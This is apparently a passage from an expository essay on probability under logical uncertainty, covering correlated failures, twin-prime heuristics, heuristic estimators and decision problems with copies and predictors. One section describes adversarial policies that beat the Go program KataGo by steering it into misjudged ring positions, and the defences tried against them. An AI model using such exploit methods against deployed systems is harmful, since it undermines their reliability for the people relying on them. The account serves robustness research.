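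People would also have to agree on which questions to include in the average and how large a loss to tolerate. The logician Kurt Gödel once suggested that mathematicians could estimate the probability that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not zero. He thought this probability should approach 1 as they check larger values of n. George Boolos asked for which n it would exceed 0.999. A standard of coherence for finite budgets would have to make that question answerable for a reasoner who has checked the first million digits and has an hour left to think.

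## Repeated and related calculations: when independence fails

The reasoner who did not know Wilson's theorem lost money by missing a connection between two statements. A reasoner can lose money this way even when each probability is reasonable on its own. If it gives each of two results a probability of 0.1, it still has to judge how likely they are to occur together, and the simplest answer, 0.1 × 0.1, assumes that they are independent.

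For any two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how far X and Y tend to be high or low together. It is zero if they are independent. Sums have no such term, since E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y] however X and Y are related. A reasoner can therefore add up the expected values of a thousand bets without knowing anything about the connections between them. It needs to know the connections to price a bet that depends on several results at once, or to judge how much the total could vary.

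### Running the same search again

In the two-move example, a search of move B had a 0.4 probability of returning 0.60, which made it worth 0.04 to the program. Suppose the program runs the search and gets 0.40 instead. The same search of the same position will return 0.40 again, so a second run is worth nothing. A model that treats each run as an independent draw still gives 0.60 a probability of 0.4 and the second run a value of 0.04. If each search uses time worth 0.02, the program will keep repeating the search even though the result cannot change.

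Rabin's randomized test for primes can go wrong in a similar way. Ten runs make a wrong answer very unlikely only if each run makes its own random pick. If the program restarts its pseudorandom generator from the same seed each time, all ten runs use the same pick and are no more reliable than a single run.

A second run has some value when the machine is unreliable. *Tables of values of pi(x) and of pi2(x)*, which gives counts of primes, recommends doing each part of the count at least twice and discarding the results if they disagree. This guards against random errors, which usually come from the computer's memory, but not against a mistake in the program, because both runs will repeat it. Guarding against that requires writing a new program. According to OEIS's *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n*, Pascal Sebah confirmed one of Thomas Nicely's record counts from scratch with his own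 implementation.

### One hundred bets

A gambler buys 100 tickets at 45 cents each, and every ticket has a 0.5 probability of paying $1. If each ticket is a bet on a different fair coin, the expected total payoff is $50, with a standard deviation of $5. If all the tickets are bets on the same unknown binary digit of π, the expected payoff is still $50, but he gets either $100 or nothing, so the standard deviation is $50. His expected gain is $5 in both cases. He has about a 0.14 probability of losing money on the coins and almost no chance of losing more than $10, whereas he has a 0.5 probability of losing the whole $45 on the digit.

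Most related calculations fall between these extremes. If n bets each succeed with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ (the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1), the variance of the number of successes is

n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 even-odds bets and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of winning bets is 16.5. The gambler has spread his risk about as well as he would with nine independent bets. Buying more tickets hardly helps, because the correlation keeps the variation in the average payoff above a fixed minimum. Yet the gambler could easily miss this correlation by looking at two tickets, since it raises the probability that both pay only from 0.25 to 0.275.

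### Twin primes

Prime numbers allow a precise test of independence because we can count them. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln n whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, a pair would occur at n with probability 1/(ln n)². Summing this over all n below 10^8 gives about 333,530 pairs, but there are actually 440,312.

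The error comes from divisibility by small primes, starting with 2. If a random number is odd, so is the number two above it, so both are odd with probability 1/2. Independence would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so correcting for 2 doubles the estimate.

For an odd prime p, the number n must avoid two remainders on division by p, the one that makes n a multiple of p and the one that makes n + 2 a multiple. That has probability 1 − 2/p, while independence would give (1 − 1/p)². The correction factor for p is

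(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = p(p − 2) / (p − 1)²,

which is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. Multiplying these in turn takes the overall correction from 2 to 1.5, then 1.41, then 1.37. As the larger primes come in, it settles at about 1.3203. G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood conjectured that the result is the right long-run density. The table compares the two predictions with the counts on PrimePages' *Twin Primes*.

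| Limit | Actual pairs | Prediction assuming independence | Prediction with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 8,169 | 6,247 | 8,248 |
| 10^8 | 440,312 | 333,530 | 440,368 |
| 10^10 | 27,412,679 | about 20,761,000 | 27,411,417 |

At 10^8, the corrected prediction is wrong by 56 pairs, or about one in 8,000. The uncorrected prediction is 24 percent too low, and raising the limit does not improve it much. If the two events were independent, the count would typically differ from the prediction by only about 600, so chance could not explain a miss of more than 100,000.

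Both predictions use the same probability, 1/ln n, that a single number n is prime. They differ only in how they assume the primality of one number is related to that of the other. The corrected prediction still relies on independence, since it multiplies the factors for different primes together. This is exactly right in the long run for any fixed list of small primes, but nobody has proved that it remains harmless when the list includes every prime that could divide n.

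### Cramér's model and Maier's theorem

In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a random model of all the primes at once. The model includes each whole number n from 3 upwards in a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If a statement is almost certainly true of the random set, mathematicians take this as evidence that it is true of the primes. As *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes, the model agrees with the prime number theorem. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the model also correctly predicts the number of primes in intervals only slightly longer than the square root of the numbers in them.

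The model treats neighbouring numbers as independent, so it implies that n and n + 1 are both prime about as often as n and n + 2. *Primes in short intervals* (2020) calls this an "obvious flaw". One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime.

The usual repair is to remove the multiples of small primes first and apply the random model to the numbers that remain. Removing the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 leaves 8 numbers in every 30, so each of these has 30/8 = 3.75 times the original probability of being prime. Both n and n + 2 remain for three values of n in every 30. The repair therefore multiplies the predicted number of twin primes by 3/30 × 3.75² ≈ 1.41, the same correction as before for these three primes.

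Cramér's model also fails for some questions about single primes. It predicts that for any fixed A above 2, every interval from x to x + (ln x)^A contains close to (ln x)^(A−1) primes once x is large enough. For x = 10^100 and A = 3, that means about 53,000 primes among 12.2 million numbers. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the prediction is false. For each A there is a δ > 0 such that, at arbitrarily large x, some of these intervals contain more than 1 + δ times the predicted number of primes and others contain less than 1 − δ times that number.

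Small primes again cause the discrepancy. Four numbers between 10 and 19 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, but only two between 20 and 29 are not. This pattern repeats every 30 numbers, so some stretches of ten have twice as many candidates for primes as others, while Cramér's model treats all stretches alike. For a fixed list of small primes, the imbalance evens out in long intervals. Maier let the list grow with x and found places where the imbalance persists. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) also traces the discrepancy to small primes, because Cramér's random set, unlike the primes, is spread evenly over the possible remainders on division by them.

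Maier's theorem has little effect on practical predictions. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) uses a Cramér-type model to justify a hope about primes in short intervals, and notes that Maier's margins are extremely small. His result does not refute the hope, but the paper concedes that it should perhaps reduce confidence in the model.

Assuming independence can also make the primes look more irregular than they are. Montgomery and Soundararajan, in an earlier paper also called *Primes in short intervals*, study a weighted count of the primes in an interval of length H placed at random below N. Cramér's model gives this count a variance of about H ln N. From other evidence, they conjecture that the true variance is about H ln(N/H) for a wide range of lengths. When H is the square root of N, the conjectured variance is half the model's prediction.

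### Programs that fail together

Engineers sometimes order several versions of a program from separate teams, run them side by side and use the answer that most of them give. This is called N-version programming, and its appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

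Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They ran every accepted version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

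The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The expected number of inputs on which three or more failed together was less than one, but the actual number was 704. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

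The programs did not fail independently, even when they were written at different universities. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

Each program is deterministic, so the only chance in the experiment is in the choice of inputs. The failures coincided because some inputs were hard for many programmers. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too.

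Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that an average version failed on 702 inputs in a million, while at least two members of an average group of three failed on about 37. That is a nineteenfold improvement, although the figure would have been about one if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

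Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged from the start that the result might not extend to other applications. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independence.

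Independence is very hard to verify for the most reliable programs. If two versions each fail on one input in a million, independence implies that both fail on one in a trillion. At a thousand tests a second, a trillion tests take about 32 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption at this level of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

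Language models have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program, so whether those versions fail independently has become a practical question again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. The lower cost removes the old objection to the method but doesn't show whether the versions will fail on different inputs.

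### When many answers arrive late

A reasoner could try to discover such connections by checking its predictions as the answers come in. This becomes difficult if it must make many related predictions before learning whether any of them was right. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study this problem for a learner that observes the results of small computations and predicts the results of ever larger ones.

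Replacing the computations with fair coins makes the correct probability clear. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and sees each coin only after making all its predictions about it. The loss on each prediction is its squared error. A sensible forecaster always predicts 0.5 and loses 0.25 each time. A "gambler" always gives heads a probability of 1, so it loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails.

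Suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads. After 1,111 predictions, the sensible forecaster has lost 277.75 and the gambler only 111, although the gambler was wrong about three of the four coins. If the fifth coin lands tails, the gambler's total loss rises to 10,111, against about 2,778 for the sensible forecaster. The lead will keep switching between them forever, because the latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of the predictions. A learner that follows whichever forecaster has the lower total loss will repeatedly follow the gambler.

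The same could happen with deterministic calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a chaotic component that appears in many large physics simulations. A forecaster that guesses the component's behaviour correctly once will get credit for thousands of correct predictions.

Giving later predictions less weight works for these coins, but any fixed set of weights fails on a new series in which the repetitions grow faster. The paper's solution, an algorithm called EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, waiting for the answer to each one before selecting the next. With the coins, it scores each forecaster at most once per coin, so the sensible forecaster loses 0.25 each time and the gambler loses 0.5 on average. The traders in the simplified market for digits of π waited for each answer for the same reason.

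EvOp eventually predicts as well as any forecaster on its list that gives the true probabilities for some series of questions. This may take a very long time, since seven coins provide 1,111,111 predictions but at most seven comparisons. The guarantee does not apply if the forecasters on the list are good but none gives the true probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved their theorem for random outcomes. They expected it to carry over to deterministic sequences that look random to every forecaster with limited resources, but had no satisfactory definition of such a sequence.

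### Independence until there is a reason against it

A reasoner that has to act now can't wait until it has seen enough answers to find every connection between its calculations. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022) propose that it should assume independence by default and revise its estimate when it finds an argument for a connection. If it knows nothing about how two quantities are related, it has no more reason to guess a positive covariance than a negative one.

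The mathematician Terence Tao described the principle in 2012, together with a rule for revising it. If two events have an obvious connection but no other apparent one, the rule is to treat them as independent after accounting for that connection. The correction for twin primes applies this rule to each small prime in turn.

The default can answer questions that look hopeless. SHA-256 is a standard deterministic function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each input has a probability of 2^−256 of doing so. With 2^256 inputs, the probability that at least one succeeds is

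1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty in such an answer. One is ordinary variation, such as finding no twin primes in a stretch where the estimate is one pair. The other is the possibility that someone will find a connection that changes the estimate completely. The probability of 0.63 does not include the second. For example, before anyone notices that one of n and n + 1 is always even, the default gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many n for which both are prime.

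#### A circuit with a shared input

Their simplest test case is a circuit of logical operations with random input bits, where the task is to estimate how often the output is 1. One example has three inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a 3/8 probability of being 1, and the output a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47, whereas the true probability is 2/8, or 0.25.

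The following wiring gives these numbers. Gate one is 1 if the first and third inputs differ and at least one of the first two inputs is 1. Gate two is 1 if the first and third inputs differ and at least one of the last two is 1. An estimator can improve its answer in two steps:

1. Both gates need the first and third inputs to differ, which has probability 1/2. If they do, each gate is 1 with probability 3/4. Treating the gates as independent from there gives 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) = 0.19.
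2. If the first and third inputs differ, one of them is 1, so at least one gate is always 1. The other gate is 0 only when the second input is 0. The probability that exactly one gate is 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

The first step reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.06, but also changes its direction, from too high to too low.

#### The missing estimator

Christiano and colleagues want a program that could do this for any quantity. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and gives no opinion without one. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, which need not be proofs, and always return a best guess. They list six properties that it should have:

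- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If it receives a proof that a quantity cannot be negative, its estimate is not negative.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change its estimate.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

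They knew of no estimator with all six. One of their attempts let the user choose which correlations in a circuit to track, but it often produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

A valid argument would sometimes make even a good estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. Someone who looks for true but misleading arguments can usually find them.

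Logical induction does not fill the gap. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture merely because it had encountered the argument from independence. It would give such arguments weight only after many of them had predicted well.

### Results since 2022

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's thesis, studies estimators for logical circuits that satisfy some of these requirements, particularly that estimates add up and respect proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, which resembles Skyrms's condition M for a reasoner's own future probabilities. The paper also discusses a "no-coincidence principle", that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains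 it. If this is true, every departure from independence has a reason that somebody could in principle point out to the estimator.

The clearest practical success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which gives an algorithm for estimating a neural network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. The algorithm instead starts with the distribution of the inputs and, without running the network on any of them, works out how each layer changes the means, the covariances and, if there is enough time, the connections among three or more units.

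In a wide network with random weights, two different units usually have a covariance of about 1/√n or less, where n is the number of units in a layer. Ignoring the more complicated connections therefore causes little error. But a unit is perfectly correlated with itself, and terms in which the same unit appears twice do not shrink as the network gets wider. These terms made the error of the simplest version of the algorithm too large, so Wu and colleagues had to calculate them separately.

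On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the improved algorithms were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which may never appear in a sample. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for networks of fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, the best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

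These networks are a favourable case because their weights are independent random numbers, which leaves few strong connections for the algorithm to miss. Training adjusts the weights together, and the theorems do not cover trained networks. The algorithm also does worse as networks get deeper.

### What would settle the matter

Examples from number theory may make the default look more reliable than it is. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument from independence for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, partly because they had no formal way to exclude bad arguments. Mathematicians also tend to propose conjectures that such arguments support, so the list is not a fair sample of mathematical questions.

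Treating cubes as a random set with the right density wrongly suggests that x³ + y³ = z³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, because the expected number of new solutions is about the same each time the range of x and y doubles. Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that it has none. The reason is algebraic, and checking for small common factors does not reveal it.

A proper test would start with a fixed estimator, so that nobody could choose convenient connections after seeing the answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest trying it on a large private collection of problems. For each problem, the estimator should reach the accepted estimate when given the right argument, and keep to it when also given misleading ones. This would test whether the estimator matches expert judgment. Testing whether the experts' default assumption of independence is reliable would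 also require questions whose answers can be calculated afterwards. They should be chosen from several fields by a rule that ignores whether independence gives a plausible answer.

The test would also have to include questions about combinations of results, since each of the 27 radar programs looked excellent on its own. Even then, a perfect score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions would show only that serious errors probably affect fewer than about 0.3 percent of questions of that kind. A reasoner that relies on a million answers at once would need stronger evidence.

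## Opponents, predictors and copies

A method that answers randomly chosen questions well can still fail when an opponent chooses the questions. In chess and Go, each of the opponent's moves sets the next position a program must evaluate. The rules fix the result of each position under perfect play, but programs estimate a chance of winning, such as 70 percent. This figure usually comes from past or simulated games, so it is a poor guide if the current opponent plays differently.

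### Averages that hide a forced loss

Suppose a program considers a move that leaves the opponent 20 possible replies, 19 that lose for the opponent and one that forces a win. If the program's simulations choose the reply at random and play the rest of the game correctly, the program wins about 95 percent of the simulations. After 95 wins in 100, the formula that Hay and colleagues use for simulations rates the move at 96/102, or about 0.94. More simulations would only narrow the uncertainty around a figure near 0.95. But a competent opponent will play the one winning reply, so the move loses.

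Minimax search avoids this mistake because, like Russell's Othello programs, it values a move by the opponent's best reply instead of the average reply. UCT, the sampling method behind many Go programs, averages over replies but gradually runs more simulations on those that have worked best for the opponent, so its average eventually approaches the minimax value. This can be slow if the opponent needs several exact moves in a row. With 20 choices at each move, a random simulation follows a particular three-move sequence once in 8,000 attempts on average.

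In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman measured how often chess contains such dangers. They say a move falls into a level-k trap if the opponent can then force a win in k moves. They examined 200 grandmaster games and 200 games generated by a computer that played a random move a third of the time and a sensible one otherwise. After 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or below in about 12 percent of the grandmaster games and up to 15 percent of the generated ones.

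They then gave UCT about as much search as minimax would need to find a trap. The table shows UCT's estimates for four boards, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The correct value for every trap move is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's estimate for its favourite move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
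| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

In level-5 and level-7 traps, UCT rated a lost position almost as highly as its top-rated move. Ramanujan and colleagues also started UCT inside a trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It soon identified a level-3 trap as lost. At level 5 its estimate stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 it found the forced loss in only some of the runs. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70 percent of its time searching more than five moves ahead, although the opponent could win within five.

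A few boards are too small a sample to estimate how often UCT makes this error. But minimax finds the forced win on them with the same amount of search or less, so UCT's error comes from averaging over replies that a good opponent would never play. Such traps are rare in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board. Ramanujan and colleagues think this helps explain why UCT has done so well there.

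### Beating superhuman Go programs

Weak players can beat Go programs that are far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, combines tree search with a neural network that estimates its probability of winning. The network learned to do this from games KataGo played against itself, so an estimate of 0.99 means roughly that KataGo would win from that position 99 times in 100 against a copy of itself.

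In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way the attacker did. The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search, but lost all 1,000 games after the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass.

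A second attacker was much harder to stop. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The table gives its results against KataGo without the added rule.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the attacker's games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

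In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include a small number of practice games that started from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against a later version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had practised more, and also tested two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, so that the program met many versions of the trick. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, the type that language models use. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

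| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used some form of the ring trick, and a human can easily defend against each form. The defences still made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Another attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that the original attack succeeded much less often against a network that combines transformer layers with the type of layer KataGo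 usually uses, though Tseng and colleagues note that this design was still vulnerable.

Poor evaluation accounts for most of this failure. In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in the program's games against itself, so the network has too few examples to learn from. A minimax search that used the same estimates would make the same mistake unless it searched far enough ahead to reach the capture.

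Treating the result of a computation as chance causes a further error when an opponent can influence which positions arise. Suppose a program badly misjudges one in a million of the positions that arise when it plays itself. Its estimates are almost perfectly calibrated for those games, but an opponent who can steer the game into one of the misjudged positions can win every time. When the program estimates a 99 percent chance of winning, that may be an accurate frequency for games against itself, but it is the wrong probability to use against this opponent.

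The bookmaker who beat a pseudorandom generator needed either its seed or more computing power than the reasoner. But the Go attackers used less computing than their target. The ring attacker used about 14 percent of the computing that went into training KataGo, because it only had to find one weakness rather than learn to play Go well.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose two agents run the same deterministic program on the same input and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

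If the agent treats the copy's move as an independent coin flip, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. If it treats both moves as the result of one computation, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. If the other player is a near-copy that makes the same move as the agent with probability q, whichever move that is, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

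Causal decision theorists accept that the two moves will match and still recommend defecting. Their theory, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper helped to develop in 1978, judges an act by what it causes. The agent's move has no influence on the copy, which may already have moved. If the copy cooperated, defecting brings 5 instead of 3, and if the copy defected, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Cooperating is evidence that the copy has cooperated too, but it does not make the copy cooperate. Similarly, a barometer that points to "fair" is evidence of good weather, but pushing the needle to "fair" does not improve the weather.

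Opponents of causal decision theory reply that a program can't break its link with its copy in the way that pushing a barometer's needle breaks the needle's link with the weather. They argue that imagining the program defecting while its copy cooperates means imagining one program giving two answers to the same input, which is logically impossible. A causal theorist can answer that all deliberation by a deterministic agent involves such impossibilities, since the agent considers several acts but its program can produce only one. Demski and Garrabrant consider the problem unsolved, and observe that whether an agent seems to control both moves depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

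The coin-flip model is mistaken whether or not the agent should cooperate with its copy. Suppose there is a fee of 2 to play. An agent that uses this model expects to gain 3 − 2 = 1 by paying and defecting, but the copy also defects, so the agent loses 1. A causal decision theorist who knows that both players will defect expects a payoff of 1, which is less than the fee, and declines to play. Causal decision theorists and those who cooperate disagree about which act to choose, and better predictions would not settle that disagreement. Experience need not settle it either, since the folk theorem for inductive agents allows both cooperation and defection.

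### Counterfactual mugging

Predictors raise a similar problem, because their behaviour can depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. Vladimir Nesov described an example in 2009 on the website LessWrong and called it counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. In the example, the coin lands tails.

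Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent should follow the policy that looked best before the toss, and so should pay. A causal decision theorist would make a binding promise to pay before the toss and the prediction, but without one would refuse to pay after tails.

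In another version, a distant digit of π replaces the coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 had it learned that the digit was even. The agent has not computed the digit and gives even and odd a probability of 0.5 each. The predictor then computes the digit, finds that it is even and asks for $100.

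The main argument for treating the two versions alike is that they look the same before anyone has computed the digit. The policy of paying is again worth $4,950, so someone designing an agent at that point would want it to pay. Repetition supports this, because if the predictor uses a new digit each time and half of them are odd, agents that pay gain an average of $4,950 per round and agents that refuse gain nothing.

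One argument against paying is that the coin could have landed heads, whereas the digit could never have been odd. In a single round, the agent would give up $100 for a gain that was mathematically impossible from the start. A supporter of paying can reply that the coin's result was also settled by the time the predictor asked, and that a deterministic coin could not have landed heads either.

Using a calculation instead of a coin also makes it harder to decide which earlier state of belief should guide the agent. The obvious choice for a coin is the moment before the toss, but for a calculation the agent could go back to before its last step, before it learned the method or before it knew any arithmetic. Hardly anyone would pay a predictor who said, "I would have given you $10,000 if 2 + 2 were 5." Going back further also means relying on worse probabilities, such as the partly arbitrary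 early prices of a logical inductor. Demski and Garrabrant list this as the open problem of logical updatelessness, which is how to combine Dai's theory with uncertainty about logic.

The prediction may be unclear. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do on learning that it is even. An agent that checked the calculation would discover that this was false, and the rules do not determine whether it should then pay. The coin does not raise this problem, because an agent can see tails without any contradiction.

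A predictor that can compute digits in advance could also choose only even ones, and agents with a policy of paying would then lose $100 every time. If a fraction h of the digits are odd, the policy is worth $10,000h − $100(1 − h), which is positive when h is above about 1 percent. A repeated bet on digits therefore resembles a repeated bet on coins if the predictor has to choose the digits by a rule that ignores their values. This doesn't settle whether an agent should pay in a single round once it knows the digit.

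### Choosing at random on purpose

An agent can also make its own choice random, for example by tossing a coin. This differs from treating a fixed result as random, because the agent's action can vary. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) explains the standard Bayesian argument that randomizing never helps. The expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the options, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them.

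This argument assumes that the state of the world does not depend on how the agent chooses. Icard gives the example of an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who learns the agent's strategy before choosing a move. An agent that always plays rock will lose every game, but one that plays each move with probability 1/3 will win as often as it loses, because knowing those probabilities does not help the opponent.

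Randomising can also help with the adversarial offer from Oesterheld and colleagues. The agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a risky option that pays 1 only if a run of the agent's program chooses the sure one. A deterministic agent that knew every logical truth and always took the better option would contradict itself, because it would know which option its program chooses and the other option would always be better.

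Suppose instead that the agent takes the sure option with probability p, and that the predictor's run of the program makes its own coin tosses. The agent's expected reward is

0.5p + (1 − p)p = 1.5p − p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 0.75, where it equals 0.5625. If the agent uses a pseudorandom generator and the predictor knows the seed, the prediction always matches the choice. The risky option then pays nothing, so the agent can do no better than the sure 0.5.

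Treating a fixed prediction as random would be worse. An agent with a deterministic program might assign probability 0.75 to the predictor's run of that program having chosen the sure option. It would then value the risky option at 0.75 and take it. The predictor's run would have made the same choice, so the agent would get nothing.

#### Limited memory

Icard argues that random choice also provably helps agents with limited memory, even if they are ideal in every other way. The absent-minded driver, a problem Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, is an example. A driver's route has two identical motorway exits, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1.

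A driver with a fixed rule makes the same choice at both exits, so he gets either 0 or 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which reaches 4/3 when p is 2/3. The Bayesian argument does not rule this out, because the driver uses one rule twice and the expected payoff is no longer a simple weighted average of the payoffs from the two fixed rules. The two choices must also be independent. A pseudorandom generator that restarted from the same seed at each exit would give the same answer both times, and the driver would never leave at the second exit.

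#### Programs that reason about themselves

An agent that knows its own choice for certain may be unable to evaluate the alternatives. If it knows that it will not do A, the probability of a result B given A is 0/0. An agent that actually takes each option with some small probability avoids dividing by zero.

The problem remains when proofs replace probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. It takes the $5 if it proves that it would get more that way, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proves that it would get $5 by taking the $5 and nothing by taking the $10. It then takes the $5, which makes the claim about the $10 true, because classical logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to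 their own provability, to show that such a proof exists and that a long enough search will find it.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a way for programs to reason about one another without contradiction. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with probability above p?" The program may toss coins and may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

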